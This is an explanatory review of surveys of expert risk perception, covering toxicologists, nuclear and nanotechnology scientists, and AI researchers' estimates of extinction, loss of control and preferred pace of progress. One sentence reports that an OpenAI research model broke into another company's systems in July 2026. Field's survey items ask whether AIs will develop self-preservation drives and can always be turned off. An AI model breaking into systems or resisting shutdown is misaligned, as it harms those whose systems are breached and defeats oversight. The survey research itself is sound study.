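Regulators relied heavily on animal tests to judge whether chemicals endanger people, but many of the toxicologists surveyed doubted those tests. In Canada, 66% of toxicologists agreed that animals' reactions to a chemical reliably predict humans' reactions, and only 51% agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. The Canadian public, by contrast, was more likely to agree with the statement about cancer (82%) than with the general one (60%).

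The toxicologists had scientific reasons for doubt. Laboratories often give animals very large doses, and 86% of the British toxicologists agreed that cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. Most (71%) thought that the models used to extrapolate from high doses to low ones also tend to overestimate risk.

Slovic and colleagues wanted to find out whether toxicologists would agree about actual results, so they gave the Canadians a summary of four studies of bromoethane, an industrial chemical that the US National Toxicology Program had tested on male and female rats and mice. They called it "Chemical B" so that nobody could rely on its reputation. Respondents used the programme's definitions to decide whether each study provided clear, some, equivocal, inadequate or no evidence of cancer.

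The share of respondents who agreed with the majority of the programme's expert panel ranged from 56% for female mice to 22% for male rats. Only eight people matched the panel on all four studies. Among British toxicologists, eight also did so, out of twice as many respondents. Everyone had the same results and definitions, so unequal access to the data cannot explain the disagreement.

The Canadians' risk estimates did not fully determine what they would accept. About 59% considered Chemical B a probable or possible cause of cancer in humans, and 53% would accept it in indoor air at one part per billion, so at least a tenth must have held both views. Three-quarters judged the toxicity of another chemical, used in making rubber, to be low to moderate, but only a quarter found it acceptable in the teats of babies' bottles, and 49% objected.

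Toxicologists who doubt animal tests do not necessarily want stricter regulation, since many think the tests exaggerate the danger. STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), a later survey of 937 members of the US society, is consistent with this. No more than a tenth thought animal testing unnecessary, and only about a quarter wanted regulators to follow the precautionary principle, which STATS described as banning a substance suspected of causing harm before scientists agree that it does.

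### Gender and worldview among toxicologists

In Britain, women were more likely than men to see a moderate or high risk in 27 of the 29 hazards. The largest gaps were for nuclear waste and nuclear reactors. Canadian women also tended to give higher ratings than men, especially for asbestos and breast implants. Researchers often find this difference among the public, and sharing a profession had evidently not removed it.

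The Canadian questionnaire also included a few statements about worldviews, the values central to the theory of cultural cognition. Slovic and colleagues averaged each toxicologist's ratings of 38 hazards and compared the averages with their answers to these statements. Toxicologists who saw more risk were more likely to agree that people in authority tend to abuse their power (a correlation of 0.25) and that greater equality would reduce the country's problems (0.20). They were also less willing to let society impose very small risks on people without their consent (−0.20).

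These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the toxicologists' average ratings, close to the share Sjöberg found for worldview scales in general. The correlations for individualism and for enthusiasm about technology were even weaker and could be due to chance.

Worldview was even less clearly connected to how toxicologists interpreted the Chemical B studies. Those who saw stronger evidence of cancer were more likely to be women and to consider nuclear power dangerous. But they were less likely to think that people in authority abuse their power, the reverse of the pattern for general risk ratings. The researchers found these predictors by automatically searching roughly 70 candidates, of which three or four would normally appear significant by chance, so the result is poor evidence that worldviews affect how toxicologists read data.

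### Nuclear waste

Surveys of toxicologists cover a single discipline, so they cannot show much about differences between disciplines. *Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers from several fields on nuclear energy and nuclear waste. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes* (Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, 1991) describes what appears to be the same survey, which used random samples of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. The reported response rates were 67% and 75%, about twice those in the surveys of toxicologists.

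The scientists differed considerably among themselves. When asked about permanent storage of nuclear waste, 25% saw "extreme" risk or "a lot" of risk, while 43% saw slight or no risk. Among the public in the two states, 56% chose one of the two highest levels.

Life scientists tended to see greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. They also wanted stronger environmental management and strongly opposed imposing risks on people without their consent. The disciplines therefore disagreed about what society should tolerate as well as how dangerous nuclear waste was.

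Perceived risk also varied by employer. Scientists at universities or in state and local government saw more risk than business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private research laboratories. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found this difference independently of field, so it does not arise merely because federal laboratories employ more physicists and universities more biologists. However, with 1,011 respondents, even a fairly small difference can be statistically significant.

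Separating the effect of employer from the effect of field does not rule out self-selection. A physicist who thinks nobody can store nuclear waste safely may never apply to a nuclear laboratory, or leave one after a few years.

*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, a 1997 article by Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic, analysed the views of biological and physical scientists from the same two states. Men saw substantially less nuclear risk than women, and neither scientific training nor attitudes to nature and technology explained the difference. The effects of gender and discipline added together, so women in the life sciences tended to see more risk than men in those fields or women in the physical sciences.

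Political ideology seemed to matter less. When Jenkins-Smith and colleagues controlled for other beliefs, conservative state legislators still saw less risk in nuclear waste than liberal ones, but ideology did not predict scientists' ratings. The controls included whether a person thought shutting down production was the only solution to radioactive waste. If ideology influences that belief, controlling for it would hide part of ideology's effect, though the effect remained among legislators despite the same control. Older scientists saw somewhat less risk, which might reflect experience, generational differences or the departure of more worried colleagues.

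Scientists can also recommend a safety standard that differs from their best estimate of the danger. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts’ Beliefs to Safety Standards*, designed a survey about low doses of radiation to examine this. One theory is that radiation causes cancer only above a threshold, another that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, and a third that small doses do disproportionate harm. A scientist who believes in a threshold may still want regulators to assume that risk is proportional to dose, as a precaution.

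Barke and colleagues surveyed scientists at federal nuclear laboratories and members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear and environmental issues. Comparing these groups is useful for studying a polarised dispute, but it cannot isolate the effect of working at a laboratory, since people join campaigning organisations largely because of views they already hold.

### Nanotechnology

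Nanotechnology uses materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre, where they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of 404 US and Canadian experts: 180 scientists and engineers who develop the materials, 121 health and safety scientists who study their effects, and 103 people who assess or regulate the risks for government. Only 16% of the developers responded, about half the rate of the other groups, perhaps because many of the researchers' contact details were out of date.

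Most respondents in every group thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but 61% of developers thought the benefits were *much* greater, compared with 44% of health and safety scientists and 28% of regulators. Regulators were also the most likely to say they did not know. The groups then rated the risk of 14 situations, such as exposure at work or the use of nanomaterials in cosmetics. They largely agreed about which were riskier, but developers consistently gave the lowest ratings and regulators the highest. The differences were significant in nine of the 14.

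Beaudrie and colleagues combined the ratings into an index and tried to explain why it varied. They began with the three groups alone and added other factors in stages. The coefficient in the table measures how much more risk regulators saw than developers, after allowing for the factors added so far.

| Factors included | Variation explained | Coefficient for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group only | 3.9% | 0.22 |
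| Plus gender, education and year of degree | 7.4% | 0.18 |
| Plus discipline and employer | 7.9% | 0.06 |
| Plus beliefs about how new and uncertain the risks are | 16.9% | 0.02 |
| Plus attitudes to regulation | 24.6% | 0.00 |
| Plus ratings of other technologies' risks | 39.3% | 0.04 |

The coefficient for regulators was no longer significant once the analysis included discipline and employer. The researchers conclude that members' attitudes explain the gap between the groups better than group membership does. But expert group and employer largely overlapped in this sample. Of the regulators, 97% worked for government and none for a university, while more than four-fifths of the other experts were academics. Adding discipline and employer explained only another 0.5% of the variation, which suggests that the coefficient fell because these factors overlap with being a regulator. The survey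 therefore could not reliably separate the effects of role, discipline and employer. It also included too few people from private companies to draw firm conclusions about industry.

Controlling for the attitudes added later could also hide an effect of the job. Regulators might learn at work that existing tests work badly for nanomaterials, come to regard the risks as new and uncertain, and change their risk ratings as a result. An analysis that holds this belief constant would remove that effect and make the job look irrelevant.

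Ratings of other technologies are a better test of selection. Respondents rated ten familiar hazards, including nuclear power, pesticides and vaccines. People who saw more risk in these hazards also saw more in nanotechnology, and their ratings of the hazards were the strongest predictor in the full analysis. But the three groups' average ratings of the familiar hazards were almost the same. Regulators rated nanotechnology as riskier than the familiar hazards, while developers rated it as safer.

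Regulators did not give higher ratings to nuclear power and vaccines as well, which counts against the explanation that government agencies simply hired anxious people. People could still have chosen their jobs because of their views about nanotechnology itself. Someone excited by a new material is more likely to spend years developing it, and may also have more to lose if regulators restrict it. The developers thought nanotechnology's benefits were considerably more novel than its risks, whereas the regulators saw little difference.

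People with more recent degrees saw slightly more risk, even in the full analysis. As with the older nuclear scientists, the difference might reflect either experience or generation.

### Physicians and toxicologists

*Expert vs. public perception of population health risks in Canada* (Krewski, Turner and colleagues, 2012) provides a partial check on these findings. It reports a 2004 survey of 75 physicians and 50 toxicologists in Canada about 30 hazards. Responses differed by "professional affiliation", but this meant a person's profession, so the survey cannot confirm the effect of working for industry.

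Physicians saw less risk than toxicologists in vaccines, medical X-rays, blood transfusions and breast implants, while toxicologists saw less risk in pesticides and genetically modified food. Each profession tended to see less risk in hazards close to its own work, although the survey cannot show whether familiarity was the reason. The pattern did not hold for every hazard, since toxicologists also rated stress and genetic make-up as riskier than physicians did.

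The professions disagreed more sharply about who should decide which health risks are acceptable. Among toxicologists, 54% thought government agencies should decide, compared with 19% of physicians. Toxicologists also had more confidence in information from government and industry.

Men and women gave almost identical ratings, averaging 2.67 and 2.71 respectively on a four-point scale. This conflicts with the earlier survey of Canadian toxicologists, but the sample included only about 42 women and mixed two professions. Krewski and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been too small to detect a difference. The physicians may also have been unrepresentative, because the researchers put questionnaires in 1,500 medical newsletters and only 5% came back. The result is a reason not to treat the gender gap as universal, but it does not outweigh the larger surveys.

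### Patterns across the technologies

Scientists who develop or sell a technology tended to see less risk in it than those who study its harms. This pattern held for industry toxicologists and nanotechnology developers. It was less clear in the nuclear survey, because the employer categories mixed people who worked on nuclear technology with many who did not.

Working for government had no consistent effect on scientists' views of risk. Government toxicologists had views similar to those of academics on animal cancer tests, and nanotechnology regulators saw more risk than academic developers did. In the nuclear survey, scientists in state and local government had views similar to those of university scientists, while those at federal organisations saw less risk. The federal government was responsible for producing and storing much of the waste. A scientist's role, and what the employer wants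 from the technology, may matter more than whether the employer is public or private.

Women saw more risk than men in the toxicology and nuclear surveys. In the nanotechnology survey, this difference disappeared once Beaudrie and colleagues controlled for attitudes to regulation, and in the later Canadian survey men and women hardly differed. Toxicologists' worldviews were modestly linked to their general risk ratings, but ideology did not predict nuclear scientists' ratings. Beaudrie and colleagues dropped social and political values from their final analysis because these values added nothing significant.

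A person's general tendency to see danger was a more reliable predictor. Canadian toxicologists who rated one hazard as highly risky usually rated others that way too, even hazards as different as nuclear power and street drugs. The nanotechnology experts showed much the same pattern.

Scientists with the same kind of job also disagreed a great deal. The expert group a scientist belonged to explained, on its own, only 4% of the variation in ratings of nanotechnology. In Canada, 42% of industry toxicologists accepted that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in humans, while 42% of academic toxicologists did not.

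## Large surveys of AI researchers

The surveys of toxicologists, nuclear scientists and nanotechnology experts each reached at most about 1,000 people. Surveys of AI researchers have been much larger. One in October 2023 had 2,778 participants, and another in mid-2024 produced 4,260 usable responses. The answers show how much researchers disagree about the dangers of AI, and whether their views vary much by employer, gender or career stage. They can't show who would approve the release of a particular system, because most of the questions are about AI as a whole and some are about harms that may be decades away.

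### Estimates of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they emailed researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 18,500 addresses worked, and 15% of those researchers responded. The survey closed on 24 October 2023, but the final article did not appear in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* until October 2025.

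Grace and colleagues asked all respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The extremely bad outcome received a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

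Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 38% |
| The chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
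| The chance that it does so within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| The chance that it does so because humans cannot control it | 661 | 51% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet a larger share of respondents, by 4 percentage points, gave it at least a 10% chance. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, since different people answered each question, but it is a reason not to treat the percentages as precise measurements.

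The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Over the same period, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

Researchers were almost evenly divided about how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected every project equally. Of the respondents, 35% chose slower progress, 39% faster progress and 27% the current speed. Only 5% chose "much slower" and 16% "much faster".

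Respondents agreed far more about research on reducing AI's risks, with 70% saying society should prioritise it more, up from 49% in 2016. People who disagree about the danger can easily support such research because it doesn't require them to give up any of AI's benefits. Slower progress would delay the benefits as well as the harms, so a researcher's answer about the pace of progress also depends on how much risk they would tolerate to have the benefits sooner.

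### Who answered

Non-response bias could be large when 85% of the people invited do not take part. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 22%, compared with 38% among respondents.

Grace and colleagues tried to avoid attracting mainly people worried about AI. Their invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. But the emails linked to earlier surveys, so recipients who followed the links could have guessed that this one would ask about extinction.

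They also used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to reply.

These imbalances probably had little effect on the overall result. For example, if industry researchers made up 30% of non-respondents, they would make up about 18% of respondents. Even if the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance differed by 10 percentage points between industry researchers and academics, correcting the imbalance would change the overall share by only about one point. However, the check covers only characteristics in public records, and worried academics may still have been more willing to reply than unworried ones.

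Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so few of them can have been committed campaigners on either side. Respondents who had thought more about these impacts gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the subject might have worried these respondents, or that worry might have led them to think about it.

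The size of that difference is doubtful. According to the article's appendix, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. But only 38% of all respondents gave it at least 10%. These figures can all be right only if hardly any of the roughly 1,000 people who had thought about it an intermediate amount gave it at least 10%.

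### Worries in researchers' own words

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that a team at University College London ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team listed people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint website since 2020, including social scientists who study AI, and invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, without offering payment.

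The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey. About 5% of those invited finished it, compared with about 14% for AI Impacts. The analysis used 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. They came from 92 countries, most often the United States (25%), Britain (11%) and China (8%), although the survey was available only in English.

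One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people typed an answer. The team assigned each answer to up to three of 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

That last figure depends on how the team defined the category. Another 4% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified safety fears and 1% the disempowerment of humans. Including all of these would bring the total to at most 12%, and some of them concern more ordinary problems, such as relying on poorly aligned systems for important decisions. Even on this broadest count, most researchers were more worried about something else.

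### How 3% and 38% can both be right

The two surveys seem to conflict because they asked different questions. The AI Impacts survey asked about probability, and 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Respondents to the UCL survey could name only one main worry, and about 3% chose existential risk.

A researcher's main worry about AI is a poor guide to their risk estimates. A researcher may think that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and is almost certain to spread false information. Asked to name one worry, they might choose false information because it is already doing harm or seems easier to prevent. A colleague who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might still name extinction because so many people would die.

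The AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven future scenarios deserved. False information ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set incorrectly ranked only seventh by the share of respondents who chose "extreme" concern. Respondents could therefore give extinction a substantial probability and still be more concerned about other harms.

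Neither result shows that most researchers dismiss existential risk, or that a third of them consider it AI's main danger. The samples also differed, since AI Impacts invited only authors from selective conferences and a journal, while UCL included people who apply AI in other sciences.

### The dispute over framing

Critics of the AI Impacts survey argue that its questions made extinction seem more likely. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to asking people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher takes for granted. He also thought a careful analysis of the risks would have been more useful for policy than the survey's focus on how much people should worry. Another researcher,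 Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part in the survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues add that the survey treated researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and rules out other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team behind the later survey valued researchers' answers as evidence of current perceptions, not as predictions.

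Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, published *FAQ*, a reply on its methods, in October 2025 (Grace, 2025). Grace and colleagues also defend the survey in the journal article from the same month, arguing that AI researchers know the technology and its history well enough to make useful guesses. They do not claim that these guesses are reliable. They randomly varied the wording of many questions to measure how much it affected the answers.

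Question wording strongly affected predictions about timing. Respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence in 17 years when they were given a probability and asked for the year, but in 34 years when they were given a year and asked for the probability. Asking about the automation of every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues accept that such large effects are evidence against the accuracy of even the average answers. They also cite research in which the public's estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether people had seen examples of very unlikely events.

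Dietterich is right that the assumption can inflate a risk estimate. A researcher who sees a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence will ever exist, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, should put the overall risk of disaster from it at 5%. But this cannot explain most of the result, because the three direct questions about extinction did not include the assumption, and a slightly higher share of respondents gave at least 10% on each. Some respondents may still have carried the assumption over from the earlier question, and asking directly about extinction may make it easier to imagine.

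The open-ended question is also biased, because it allows respondents to name only one worry and leaves out any others they have. Either wording may be adequate for comparing groups, since each probably shifts the answers of academics and industry researchers in much the same direction. The differences between groups are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

### Risks weighed against benefits

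O'Donovan and colleagues also asked about the balance of risks and benefits, which is closer to the question of what makes a risk acceptable. Among AI researchers, 87% thought the benefits equalled or outweighed the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The two groups agreed much more closely about the harms, and both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime.

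The 87% combines people who see little danger with people who see a great deal of danger and equally large benefits. Luye Bao and colleagues separated these views in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025). They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and used a statistical technique to group them by the pattern of their answers. The table gives the group sizes reported by O'Donovan and colleagues.

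| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. This view was about twice as common among scientists as among the public. Knowing more about AI evidently does not lead most people to dismiss its dangers.

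This matters for deployment because ambivalent people may change their minds more easily. Suppose one engineer expects a release to bring 10 units of benefit and 1 of harm, while an ambivalent colleague expects 100 of benefit and 90 of harm. Both would release the system. If new tests showed that the harm would be a fifth greater than each had expected, the first engineer would still release it, but the colleague would now expect 108 units of harm and refuse. Before the tests, both would have given the same answer to a survey that asked only whether benefits exceed risks.

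Other surveys found a similar mix of optimism and caution. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Asked to choose, 77% gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. Members who chose the first option could still disagree about what balance is acceptable.

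The Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that the experts were more optimistic about AI but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

### Employer, gender and belief in AGI

Among the UCL respondents, researchers at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks, and they named somewhat different worries of their own. Men and women differed by a similar amount, but respondents who believed AGI is inevitable differed more from those who didn't.

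| Main worry | Share of one group | Share of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | 7% in firms | 4% elsewhere |
| Jobs | 9% in firms | 7% elsewhere |
| Environmental harm | 0% in firms | 2% in universities and research organisations |
| Bias | 8% of women | 4% of men |
| Hype | 2% of those who think AGI inevitable | 10% of those who do not |
| Existential risk or alignment | 5% of those who think AGI inevitable | 1% of those who do not |
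| Privacy | 5% of those who think AGI inevitable | 2% of those who do not |

The team tested about 50 categories, so comparing two groups at the usual 5% threshold would probably produce two or three false positives. The differences between firms and universities on hype and the environment are probably too large to be due to chance, but the 2-point difference on jobs is less certain.

The hype category also covers exaggerated claims about danger, which may explain why people in companies were more worried about hype even though companies often benefit from it. One answer in the category complained that people either overhype AI or see it as an evil in itself. A researcher who thinks critics exaggerate could therefore both worry about hype and say that the public worries too much. Loyalty to an employer could lead someone to hold both views, as could long experience of what the systems cannot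 do.

On many subjects, researchers' views differed little by employer. Similar shares in every sector thought that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to do so. Among industry researchers, 43% wanted companies to need creators' explicit permission to use their work as training data, close to the 47% of academics, even though companies have an interest in using it freely. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects.

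Grace and colleagues report that respondents in academia and industry, among other groups, gave different answers about long-run outcomes. Their sample is poorly suited to measuring this difference because industry researchers were much less likely to take part. The "industry" category is also very broad. It groups a researcher at a frontier lab, who may see unreleased models and own shares in the company, with someone who uses AI to inspect parts in a factory. These surveys therefore provide little evidence about how working at a frontier lab affects researchers' views.

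Women saw more risk than men in the toxicology and nuclear surveys, but among AI researchers the difference depended on the type of risk. In the AI Impacts survey, women gave lower probabilities than men to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, though only about one respondent in ten was a woman. In the UCL survey, women were twice as likely as men to worry most about bias, and more of them thought it important that regulators consider how AI affects different groups. If this pattern is general, women might think a catastrophic failure less likely than men do, but object more often to a release that would treat some users unfairly.

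Of the UCL respondents, 51% thought AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, and more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reports that they saw more benefits than risks overall. Since they were more worried about the worst outcome but also wanted more speed, they must, as a group, differ from other researchers in their risk tolerance or their view of the benefits. Some may also have reasoned that holding back prevents little harm if AGI will arrive anyway.

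This comparison is between groups and does not show that individuals held both views. Only 5% of the people who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, so those who wanted speed may mostly have been outside that 5%.

About four in ten UCL respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew. In the AI Impacts survey, slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than wanted slower progress. The wording may explain much of the difference, because someone who would like "somewhat faster" progress can still object to "as quickly as possible".

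O'Donovan and colleagues argue that their results support the idea that distance from a technology makes people more confident in it, which is part of MacKenzie's certainty trough. The variety of worries they found is consistent with this idea but does not test it. A test would need to measure each person's certainty and how closely they work with the systems in question.

### Career stage and research field

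There is little evidence that career stage affects how AI researchers see risk. Grace and colleagues report that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome. Neither years in the field nor citation count significantly affected when they expected high-level machine intelligence.

To compare answers about timing, Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by time in the field and again by citations. Each group had between 36 and 65 people. With groups that small, a yes-or-no question could easily fail to show a true difference of 15 percentage points.

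Most respondents were also fairly new to their subject. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they had worked in their own area of AI for a median of five years. A comparison of newer and more experienced researchers may therefore amount to comparing doctoral students with people who recently finished a doctorate, which would show little about how people change over a whole career.

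Citations are also an imperfect measure of seniority, because a young researcher can write one highly cited paper. The highly cited researchers who did not respond to the survey may also have held different views from those who did. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their respondents by gender, sector and several beliefs, but not by career stage. None of the large surveys compared the risk tolerance of senior and junior researchers.

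Differences between fields also look small where researchers have measured them. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two machine-learning conferences in 2022 to six publications and conferences in 2023. People who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as those who had not, and the two groups' predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence differed by about three months. All of these researchers work on AI, so this is closer to a comparison of subfields than of separate disciplines.

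Specialists in computational linguistics answered a separate survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 people took part, about 5% of the target population, so dividing them by seniority would leave small and possibly unrepresentative groups. The result is also hard to compare directly with the AI Impacts figures, because some people may call a 1% chance "plausible" while others may reserve the word for chances closer to 30%.

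The clearest demographic difference was regional. Respondents who earned their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than others did. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed a difference in the same direction. Grace and colleagues do not establish why. An engineer who expects powerful AI sooner might want stronger safeguards now, or might feel more pressure from competitors.

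### Opinion since the surveys

The AI Impacts and UCL answers are now more than two years old. As Tech Brew noted, the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Both surveys also came before an OpenAI research model broke into another company's systems in July 2026. In July 2025, Grace replied to a forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that results from a 2024 AI Impacts survey "should be out soon". The journal article that followed in October covers only 2022 and 2023.

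In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned of a real risk that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and said that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

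Many people with a financial or professional interest in frontier AI were willing to express concern publicly by signing the statement. The signatures can't be used to estimate what share of lab employees agree, because people chose whether to sign and those who declined gave no reasons. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, so someone who wanted current releases to continue could consistently sign it.

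*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% of respondents preferred slower progress. The two figures do not establish that opinion shifted, although a shift would be natural after the incidents of 2026. The 2023 question concerned the speed of all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an answer. A researcher who wanted to halt work on the most powerful models but hoped for faster progress in medical imaging would count as cautious in one survey and eager in the other. To measure any change, researchers would have to ask the 2023 question again of a sample recruited in the same way.

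## Smaller surveys of beliefs, familiarity and tolerable risk

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys cover thousands of researchers but give few clues to why some fear a catastrophe and others do not. Four smaller surveys, with 59 to 272 respondents each, give more. Severin Field asked AI experts what they believed about advanced AI and how much they knew about safety research. Other teams surveyed leaders of the AI safety community, specialists in AI risk, and US national security practitioners. The practitioners also said how much risk they thought society should accept.

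### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the work.

Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average scores.

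| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
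| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

The safety researchers' scores probably come from only seven people, because their averages are all multiples of one-seventh. Field reports that safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, which would be ten people out of 111. But the published percentages for each type of job fit a total of 86, which implies 57 academics, 14 people in industry and 8 safety researchers. The safety researchers' disagreement with academics about whether people overstate the risks is too large to be due to chance, even with so few people, but a group this small, mostly from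 one fellowship, cannot represent a whole field.

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. They differed by 0.30 points on whether the risks are overstated, but only 14 respondents were from industry, so the margin of error on that difference is about 0.7 points. This makes the survey poor evidence that people in industry worry less than academics. Industry researchers were also the group least likely to call safety work a waste of time, although their employers might seem to have the most to lose from delays.

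Field found that respondents who thought the risks overstated were also more likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that people can always turn them off. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The opposing view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", is that advanced AIs will develop drives of their own and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The two views were also associated with different preferences about when to build AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

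These clusters group statements rather than people. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The same correlations could appear if researchers were spread smoothly between the two views, so they do not show that experts form two camps.

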